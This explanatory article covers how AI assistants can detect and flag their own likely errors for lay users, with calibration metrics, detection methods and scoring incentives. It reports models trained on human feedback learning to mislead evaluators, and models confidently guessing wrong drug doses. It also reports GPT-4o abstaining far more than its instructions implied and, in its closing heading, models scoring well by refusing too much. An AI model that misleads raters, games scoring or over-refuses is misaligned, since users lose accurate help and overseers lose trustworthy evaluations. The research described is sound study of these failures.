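# Training AI assistants to flag their own likely errors to non-expert users

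## What a useful warning must do, and how to measure it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in fluent prose, and some of their answers are wrong. An assistant can warn of this by attaching a confidence percentage to the answer, softening the wording ("probably", "I'm not sure"), declining to answer, citing sources, criticising its own draft, or advising the reader to check elsewhere. All of these are *flags*, meaning messages in or beside an answer that mark all or part of it as likely wrong or in need of checking.

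Flags matter most to lay users, who lack the knowledge to judge an answer themselves. A cardiologist will probably spot a mistake in an answer about a heart drug without a flag, but a patient has little else to rely on.

### A wrong dose in fluent wording

Suppose someone with high blood pressure asks an assistant for the recommended oral dose of labetalol, a drug that treats it. The assistant gives a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily and a usual maintenance dose of 1,000 to 2,000 mg twice daily, then advises consulting a healthcare professional. The starting dose is five times too high. The British prescribing information, *Labetalol 100 mg Film-coated Tablets*, lists 100 mg twice daily and mentions daily totals of up to 2,400 mg only for severe cases that resist treatment.

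Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, wrote this answer for an experiment, along with a correct version that differs only in the numbers. They wrote similar pairs about a houseplant and a school physics problem. Each of 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly had to look at a screenshot of one answer for at least 30 seconds. Across the three topics, participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of wrong ones at 3.63. Trust in right and wrong answers differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation before the researchers revealed which were right, and by nearly two standard deviations afterwards. So participants cared a good deal about whether an answer was correct but could barely tell on their own.

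When a person writes fluently about a drug dose, that is some evidence that they know it, because someone who doesn't tends to be vague or ask a colleague. A language model generates text one word or word-fragment at a time, using probabilities learned from an enormous body of writing, so it can easily produce a smooth sentence about labetalol whether or not the number in it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, point out that models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, and that users can mistake this fluency for reliability. Participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated low-accuracy AI answers to medical questions about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

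Lay readers can spot some errors themselves, though. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people fifteen pieces of chatbot health advice, five of which the researchers judged inaccurate. About 77% of respondents disagreed that the bad advice on heartburn was accurate. Only 42% disagreed for the bad advice on a headache with disturbed vision, and 36% thought it accurate. This may be because many people know something about heartburn but few know anything about labetalol, where they would need a flag. Tone did not help much either, since respondents generally found the chatbot confident whether its wording was assertive or tentative.

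Real assistants also make dosing mistakes that a warning could prevent. Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, gave current models simulated questions from parents of diabetic children. A child with high blood sugar may need extra insulin, but the previous dose keeps working for several hours, and adding a second can push blood sugar dangerously low. On the basic version of the question, the share of responses that recommended immediate insulin without adequately warning about this risk ranged from 34% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to 98% for the ChatGPT chat interface. The failure became very rare when the question mentioned a recent dose or meal, but parents who think to mention the last dose are probably the ones who least need the warning.

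### From detection to a successful check

For a flag to protect the person asking about labetalol, several things have to go right in sequence:

- The model must detect the error. Something in its internal workings, or in its behaviour when it answers repeatedly, must differ between this answer and a sound one.
- The doubt must reach the output as a flag.
- The user must notice the flag and understand it as intended.
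- The flag must prompt the user to check.
- The check must succeed. A call to a pharmacist would settle the dose; a second chatbot might repeat the mistake.

If any link breaks, the user is left with the wrong dose. One common detection method samples several answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of error, but *SpanUQ* (2026) notes that this measure of uncertainty is lowest when a model repeats the same false claim every time. Users can also misunderstand an accurate confidence score. One of the eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer, saying "So I wouldn't need to do that". This reader would see no reason to check an answer labelled 85%, even though it has a 15% chance of being wrong.

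The idea of a chain comes from older research on warnings about physical hazards. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) organises the evidence on workplace warnings into a sequence that runs from the source of the message through attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation to compliance. A warning can fail at any stage. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) describes how computer security researchers later applied the model to browser warnings, which at first mostly failed to protect people. The researchers identified the stage at which warnings were failing and redesigned them accordingly. A later study of more than 25 million browser warnings found the modern ones extremely effective.

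A browser can use outside information about a site to warn of phishing, but an assistant without outside information about its answer must derive the warning from the same network that produced the error.

Training strongly affects whether a model flags its likely errors at all. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on example questions with good answers, which makes such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more frequent. Preference training bases the score on people's choices between pairs of answers, or on a second model that predicts those choices. These methods produce accurate flags only if the examples include such flags or the scoring gives them higher rewards.

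### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and gives the percentage chance that each answer is correct. Such a statement, in numbers or in words, is called verbalized confidence. We can judge it by two different standards.

An assistant is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group.

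Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which compares every correct answer with every wrong one. It is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Here, 6 correct and 4 wrong answers make 24 pairs. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

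The Brier score is the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), averaged over answers. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer adds 0.81 to the sum and a right one adds 0.01.

Here is how three possible patterns of confidence score on the same ten answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
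| 80% on five answers, of which four are right; 40% on the other five, of which two are right | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 99% on the six right answers; 90% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

A model that gets six of ten answers right and states 60% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the four wrong answers. If its developer adds a rule to warn whenever confidence falls below 70%, all ten answers carry a warning, and if the cutoff is 50%, none of them do. *CALIBER* (2026) makes this point about models that state their average accuracy on every question, and *JUCAL* (2026) adds that it is therefore easy to get a low expected calibration error (ECE) without making a model more useful.

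With the mix of 80% and 40% confidence, flagging answers below 50% is useful but imperfect. It marks five answers, catching three of the four errors and raising two false alarms.

If an assistant reports 99% confidence in every correct answer and 90% in every wrong one, a program that shows a warning below 95% will catch every error and raise no false alarms. But a person who reads "90%" beside a wrong answer will be reassured. Discrimination is therefore enough for triggering warnings, but scores shown to users must also be calibrated.

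*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains that the Brier score responds to both. The mixed pattern gets the best score. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating its true probability, so developers can use it as a training reward. But because it is a single number, it can mislead developers about the cause of a problem. The pattern with perfect ranking scores worse than the one with no ranking at all.

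In real models, a low calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared verbalized confidence with a signal from the model's internals and another from the consensus of its behaviour. All three had an ECE of about 0.04, with no reliable difference between them. Yet the consensus signal had more than double the resolution of verbalized confidence. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that measures how well a signal separates more accurate answers from less accurate ones. The overall figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal, so the exact ratio should be treated with caution. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem during training in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating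 Large Reasoning Models*. When they rewarded a model for accurate confidence, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model had shifted among a few commonly used confidence values to fit its average accuracy, without learning to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

ECE also depends on how researchers draw the groups. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) notes that groups of equal width give biased results when confidence values bunch together or the sample is small. Readers therefore learn little about a model's flags from a report that it is "well calibrated" unless the report also includes a measure of discrimination.

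### What a flag is worth

Discrimination measures how good the flags are, but their effect also depends on the user. The arithmetic below shows how much, using illustrative numbers that don't come from any study.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the assistant flags 70 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. Then 44% of the 160 flagged answers are wrong, compared with 3.6% of the 840 unflagged answers and 10% of all answers. This is a decent detector, since a flagged answer is about twelve times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. Suppose also that checking a wrong answer uncovers the error 80% of the time.

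| What users do | Answers checked | Wrong answers among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags; users check 10% of all answers | 100 | 10 | 8 |
| Flags; users check 30% of flagged and 5% of unflagged answers | 90 | 22.5 | 18 |
| Flags; users check 10% of flagged and 5% of unflagged answers | 58 | 8.5 | about 7 |

When users respond to the flags, they catch more than twice as many errors with slightly fewer checks. With the same detector, users who keep checking flagged answers at the old rate but check the rest less catch fewer errors than they would without flags. If they check only 5% of unflagged answers, they must check a little over 12% of flagged answers to catch just as many errors as with no flags.

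In this example, getting users to check more flagged answers helps more than improving the detector. When users check 30% of flagged answers, they catch 18 errors. A perfect detector that flagged all 100 wrong answers, with the same number of false alarms, would raise that to only 24. Keeping the imperfect detector and getting users to check 60% of flagged answers would raise it to about 35.

It is reasonable for people to check unflagged answers less, because an unflagged answer in this example is safer than an average answer was before. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) derives the general result for news headlines. A reader who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, and who thinks that fact-checkers may have looked at a headline, should believe it more when it carries no warning. The paper's experiments supported this. In one, with 1,568 participants,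 people would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines when no headline carried a label. When the researchers stamped "FALSE" on most of the false headlines, that figure fell to 16.1% for the stamped ones and rose to 36.2% for the false ones left unstamped. Adding a "TRUE" stamp to verified headlines removed this side effect, since readers could then see that an unstamped headline had not been checked.

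Sharing a headline is very different from taking a drug, and a subtler label in their other experiment had much weaker effects, but the concern also applies to AI answers. *SpanUQ* cautions that a user who sees some passages highlighted as doubtful may wrongly infer that the rest has been checked. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which one way of displaying a model's uncertainty led people to click fewer links and search the web less.

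### Overreliance, underreliance and what studies report

Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer from an assistant, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Both are behaviors rather than attitudes, a distinction Ibrahim and colleagues insist on. For example, a person may distrust an assistant but follow its advice anyway because time is short.

A flag can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. If users in the 1,000-answer example rejected every flagged answer without checking it, they would avoid 70 wrong answers but lose 90 right ones. That is sometimes worthwhile, as with a drug dose, where a wrong number could be dangerous and the user can easily call a pharmacist. It probably isn't for a recipe. Checking the flagged answers makes it possible to reduce overreliance without a matching rise in underreliance.

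Studies of flags report three kinds of outcome, and they are far from interchangeable.

Trust ratings are the easiest to collect. Participants read an answer and mark on a scale how much they believe it. After reviewing 22 studies of how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that such ratings do not show whether people rely on the right answers and reject the wrong ones. In the experiment reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a banner warned some of the 2,610 participants that the assistant was sycophantic, meaning inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The explicit warnings lowered trust slightly, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and had little effect on how far the advice swayed people. Measuring only trust would have made these labels look modestly successful.

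Researchers get a more relevant measure by recording whether participants open a source or run a search. What people say about their checking is a different measure. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verify answers at least some of the time, and only 39 people said they never do. The survey doesn't show which answers people check, or whether they check the wrong ones more often. Even a recorded click shows only that someone opened a page, which they may have misread.

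A warning should improve the accuracy of users' final decisions. To measure this, researchers have participants answer questions with the assistant's help and score their final answers. A single overall score can also be misleading here. Someone who accepted all 1,000 answers in the example would be right 90% of the time despite accepting all 100 errors. Raees and Papangelis similarly object to counting agreement with an accurate system as good reliance, because the user may merely be complying. The informative studies score decisions separately for cases where the assistant was right and where it was wrong, so that a fall in overreliance and a rise in underreliance cannot cancel each other out.

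## What a model can detect about its own errors

Developers can look for signs of a wrong labetalol dose in the probabilities the model assigned to its words, the variation among its repeated answers to the same question, its assessment of its own answer, and the network's internal activity.

### The probability of the answer's words

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or word-fragment) that could come next. If the next token is the number in a dose, a model that gives "100" a probability of 45% and "200" a probability of 30% is less certain than one that gives "100" a probability of 99%. A developer can turn these probabilities into a single score for the whole answer by multiplying them, averaging them, or calculating their entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over many possible tokens. This takes almost no extra computation,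 because the model computes the probabilities anyway.

The score is flawed because it measures certainty about wording. "100 mg twice daily" and "200 mg a day in two doses" describe the same regimen but split the probability between them, so each looks less certain than the dose itself. A long answer can look too certain, because averaging over dozens of predictable words hides one doubtful number. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) address this by combining the average entropy with the highest entropy anywhere in the answer. Their score needs only one answer, and they found no statistically significant difference in performance between it and methods that need many.

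### Agreement among repeated answers

Suppose a developer asks a model the labetalol question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Seven answers give 100 mg twice daily, two give 200 mg and one gives 500 mg, so the agreement score is 0.7.

Ten answers rarely use the same words, so the developer must first group them by meaning. One method uses a second model to test whether two answers imply each other, and groups them together if they do. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In a simple version that counts answers, groups of seven, two and one give −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, and ten with different meanings score 2.30. Without the grouping, ten different phrasings of the same dose would also score 2.30.

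When seven of ten sampled answers agree, their agreement score is 0.7, but this doesn't mean they have a 70% chance of being right. To estimate that chance, the developer must check how often answers with that score are right on questions with known solutions. The score must also be for the answer the user sees. If the assistant shows the answer 500 mg, which only one of the ten samples gave, the score is 0.1.

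Sampling works without access to the model's internals, but ten answers take ten times the computation. Agreement among the samples often ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, took eight samples per problem from two sizes of the open model Qwen3. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.80 to 0.90 on four other benchmarks.

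### Asking the model whether its answer is true

In one short extra step, a developer can also show the model the question and its proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probability the model assigns to "true".

The method goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They first found that a large model's probabilities for the lettered options in multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well. They then had models estimate the probability that their own free-form answers were right. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. But without worked examples in the prompt, the ratings were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%, and models found their own answers too plausible. Showing a model five of its answers before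 it judged one of them helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. Adding that task and two others to the training raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.85. So how well the model predicts its own errors depends a good deal on whether the questions resemble its training examples.

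### Probes on internal activations

As a network processes each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that estimates the probability of an error from these activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, converts a weighted sum of them into a probability. Once trained, it adds very little computation, but training it requires many labelled examples, and using it requires access to the network's internals.

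Probes currently look like the best option for long answers, where a single score for the whole text helps little. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Another model with web search labelled each item as supported or not. The researchers then trained probes to predict these labels token by token, so a probe can mark a doubtful date while the assistant is still writing. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text.

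Those figures measure agreement with imperfect labels. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers planted errors in accurate text, the labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Probes trained only on short answers did worse on long ones. A dose isn't quite the sort of item these probes were trained to check, although they did detect wrong answers to mathematics problems.

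### Errors that the model repeats every time

Now suppose that all ten answers to the labetalol question give the same wrong dose, 500 mg. Semantic entropy is then zero, so the dose is scored as least likely to be wrong.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors of this kind. They counted an error as consistent if fifteen random samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. They then measured how well each signal separated right answers from consistent errors, and from errors that varied. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, with probes trained on trivia:

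| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own true/false verdict | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The result for semantic entropy almost follows from the definition, since no right answer can score lower than an error with zero entropy. The drops in the other rows are more informative because they suggest that a repeated error resembles a right answer inside the network as well as in its output.

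Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, errors that varied were much rarer in larger models, but consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Checking whether a model's answers agree therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

A second model helps detect errors because different models tend to repeat different ones. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. In the last row of the table, a second model reads the first model's answer, and a probe on the second model's activations contributes to the score. Adding a second model roughly doubles the infrastructure a developer needs, and models that learned from the same mistaken web pages may still share an error.

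### Why token probability misleads after reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning ends with "so the starting dose is 500 mg", the model gives "500" a probability near 100% in the final answer, because it is repeating the line above. That probability reflects how well the answer matches the reasoning, so it can be high even when the reasoning is wrong.

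Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this explanation on models that answer questions about images. They measured how well token probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On one benchmark, a Qwen model's score fell from 0.50 without reasoning to 0.14 with it. They then blanked out every mention of the answer in the model's reasoning, kept the answer itself the same, and recalculated the probability. The score recovered to 0.48. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21, so the mentions of the answer caused most of the drop.

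Higher token probability can even be a sign that an answer is wrong. Qwen3 can run with reasoning on or off, which let Althoubi compare the two modes without changing the network. In a predictor that combined six signals, higher token probability counted in favour of the 8-billion-parameter model's answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. For the larger model, it counted against the answer in both modes.

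Agreement among a model's answers to the same problem remains a more reliable sign of correctness, though the evidence conflicts on whether reasoning improves it. Welch and colleagues found that agreement ranked answers better with reasoning on three of four benchmarks. Althoubi found a slight decline, from an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.92 for the smaller model on the main mathematics set. The model made fewer errors with reasoning, but two wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time, compared with 38% without reasoning.

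Researchers are also looking for signs of uncertainty in the model's reasoning. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measures uncertainty along the whole chain of reasoning and finds that the way it changes strongly predicts whether the final answer is right in mathematics and logic. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) reports that some parts of the chain are more informative than others, and cites work that recovered the final answer from a model's activations well before it appeared in the text. A signal of uncertainty may therefore have to come from before that point.

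Althoubi predicted errors on mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.81 by counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the model's reasoning. Without the effect of length, the AUROC dropped to 0.47, which is no better than chance. Hard problems lead to long reasoning, which contains more of every word.

### Whether confidence affects what a model does

A confidence signal that researchers can extract from a model may play no part in the model's behaviour. If so, training the model to flag its errors would mean building a connection between the signal and its behaviour from scratch. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested for such a connection in four phases.

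In one study, researchers gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded each model's confidence, measured as the probability it assigned to its chosen option, adjusted for calibration. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them. Its earlier confidence predicted these choices far better than the question's difficulty or wording did, and each extra 10 percentage points of confidence made abstaining about 12 percentage points less likely.

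To test whether confidence causes the choice to answer or abstain, rather than only predicting it, the researchers altered the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B in the third phase. They averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the activations while the model answered new questions should make it act more confident, and subtracting it should do the reverse. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence, 28.2% with no push, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. In a statistical breakdown, the researchers attributed about 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in how much confidence the model required before answering.

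This is strong evidence that something like confidence drives abstention. However, the researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining, so the difference may also reflect a general tendency to abstain.

In the last phase, the prompt told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't apply it literally. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only about 46%. A developer who writes "decline if you are less than 80% sure" into a prompt should test when the model actually declines.

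It matters more to users whether the model abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong, and the results on this are much weaker. When GPT-4o had to answer everything, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. With the option to abstain, it got 300 right and 134 wrong. Abstaining removed 63% of the wrong answers but also 53% of the right ones, so accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 64% to 69%. The prompt encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

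A follow-up suggests that verbalized confidence has the same weakness, predicting whether a model will stick to its answer better than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models, four of them reasoning models, to answer a question and rate their confidence. Each model then had to decide whether to give its answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across all the tests, the ratings' AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for predicting this decision than for predicting correctness. In Gemma 4, a probe on the activations just after the answer also predicted the later decision better, with an AUROC of 0.94 compared with about 0.66 for correctness.

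### What calibration training changes inside the model

Training can make stated confidence much more accurate. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy barely changed, at about 36%. A model that always stated 36% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.23, so the trained model had learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent.

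Guo and colleagues then examined what training had changed in the network. Before training, the model's activations as it stated its confidence already differed somewhat between high and low confidence, but it gave high numbers to right and wrong answers alike. After training, these activations were ordered more clearly from low to high confidence, and the model gave many wrong answers lower numbers. A layer-by-layer comparison showed that the overall pattern of activations had hardly changed. The researchers conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had.

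By contrast, training a model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning substantially changed the network's later layers, which suggests the model had to learn something new to interrupt itself at a doubtful step.

The sharpening account fits the evidence that confidence already influences abstention in models without this training. But the layer-by-layer comparison measures overall similarity, so it could miss a small change with a large effect on confidence. It also gives no reason to expect that training can reveal errors when the network contains no sign of uncertainty about them, such as a wrong dose that the model repeats every time.

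## Why ordinary training rewards guessing, and how to reward "I don't know"

A model can have a usable internal sign of doubt about the labetalol dose and still state the dose without hedging. Training often causes this, because developers' usual scoring methods reward guessing more than saying "I don't know".

### Why a guess beats a blank

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for the right starting dose and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by answering and 0 by declining. Even with a 1% chance, it averages slightly more by answering, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know".

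*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why confident falsehoods survive training. In its account, the falsehoods first arise in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

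The proof uses the model as a test of whether statements are true. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that the rate at which the model generates errors must be at least about twice the rate at which this test misclassifies statements. For arbitrary facts that the model has not learned, the test does little better than chance, so the model will generate many errors. The result assumes that the model's probabilities fit the training text well, so it does not apply to a model that replies "I don't know" to everything.

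Later training could therefore teach a model to decline such questions, but often it doesn't. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It guessed anyway, giving three different wrong dates in three attempts. A developer who sampled those answers would have seen that they disagreed and suspected an error.

Kalai and colleagues blame guessing on the benchmarks developers use to compare models. They examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than an answer that is fair but contains fabrications. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than a blank when the search finds nothing useful.

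OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. o4-mini would rank slightly higher on a leaderboard that reports only accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

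The comparison shows that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. It doesn't show that benchmark scoring caused the difference, because the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence developers, who prefer to release models that score well. Scoring affects a model more directly when developers use the same right-or-wrong grading as the reward in reinforcement learning, as they often do for mathematics and code. But Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under different scoring to see how much its guessing would fall.

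### A penalty for wrong answers

Their proposed repair is to choose a confidence threshold, t, and subtract t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t).

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model that maximizes its score will answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise decline.

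With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9.

Applied to the SimpleQA results, the penalty reverses the ranking of the two models. These are their scores per 100 questions:

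| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| A model that always declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The newer model now wins easily, but it does worse than a model that never answers. It was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so it was still guessing often.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues mention that earlier versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams used them. They suggest stating a confidence threshold in the instructions for each question and building it into the main benchmarks, since a few specialist tests of hallucination would have little influence beside hundreds of accuracy scores. If the threshold is unstated, the best model depends on how much harm errors would do, with more caution needed when they would do more. If it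 is in the prompt, a single model can be as bold or cautious as required.

A stated threshold would suit assistants too, since a wrong recipe does much less harm than a wrong drug dose. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match benchmark penalties to real harms, which vary with the question and the user. A company that runs a health assistant could do this more easily, because it knows roughly what its users ask about. It would still have to test whether the model follows the threshold, since GPT-4o, as we saw, declined to answer much more often than its instructions implied.

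### What human raters reward

Preference training adds a second pressure against admitting doubt. Suppose a rater compares two answers to the labetalol question that give the same dose, but one adds "I'm not certain of this figure". The plain answer is more useful if the dose is right and the hedged answer is safer if it's wrong, but a rater who doesn't know the dose can't tell which case this is. If the rater prefers the plain answer in both cases, the model learns to drop the warning from wrong answers as well as right ones.

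In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people tended to prefer answers without expressions of uncertainty in data that developers used for preference training. They also found that publicly available models rarely expressed uncertainty, even when wrong. When the researchers prompted models to express their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

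Training models to win raters' approval can also make their errors harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training, to train models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

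That is a worse problem for lay users than a missing hedge. Without a flag, they rely on the signs of error they can spot themselves, and in this experiment training made those signs less useful. The time limit matters, though, because a rater with an hour and a reference book would catch more of the errors, and training would then reward the model less for sounding right.

Both studies used models that are now long out of date, but follow-up work identified a likely mechanism. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models, which stand in for raters during preference training, gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. It also found that correcting the reward model reduced overconfidence. So learning from people's choices doesn't have to produce this bias, but developers have to look for it.

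### What declining prevents and what it withholds

Refusing to name a dose is in one respect the safest way for an assistant to flag a likely error, because the user has no wrong number to follow and no percentage or word such as "probably" to interpret. The main drawback is that the assistant also withholds answers that would have been right.

In the GPT-4o experiment in the previous section, the option to abstain prevented 229 wrong answers but withheld 337 right ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model's score falls from 274 to 166, and users would have been better off if it had answered everything. Abstaining helps overall only when a wrong answer does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a right one does good. Most people would probably put a wrong drug dose far above that threshold and a wrong film date below it.

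A model that declines to answer some questions would withhold fewer correct answers if it were better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Harder questions also reduce the loss. On SimpleQA, where o4-mini got only 24% of the questions right, a model can decline many questions without losing many right answers, but if it declined as often on easy questions, it would mostly withhold correct ones.

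A model that declines to give a specific answer can also still say something useful. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, a model that doesn't know an exact birthday could say "Sometime in autumn" rather than "September 30". For labetalol, a model could say that treatment usually starts at a low dose, and that the user can get the number from the leaflet in the box or a pharmacist. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for giving the most useful response that meets the confidence threshold. Researchers can test for it by repeating questions at several thresholds and checking whether accuracy and errors change as they should.

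An assistant that often declines may still lose users to one that doesn't, so its developer has a commercial reason to let it guess.

Abstention also doesn't prevent errors that the model repeats every time, because its confidence in them will probably exceed any reasonable threshold. Users who have seen the assistant decline other questions may then believe these errors more readily, much as readers believed unlabelled headlines more when other headlines carried warnings.

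### How a model can score well by refusing too much

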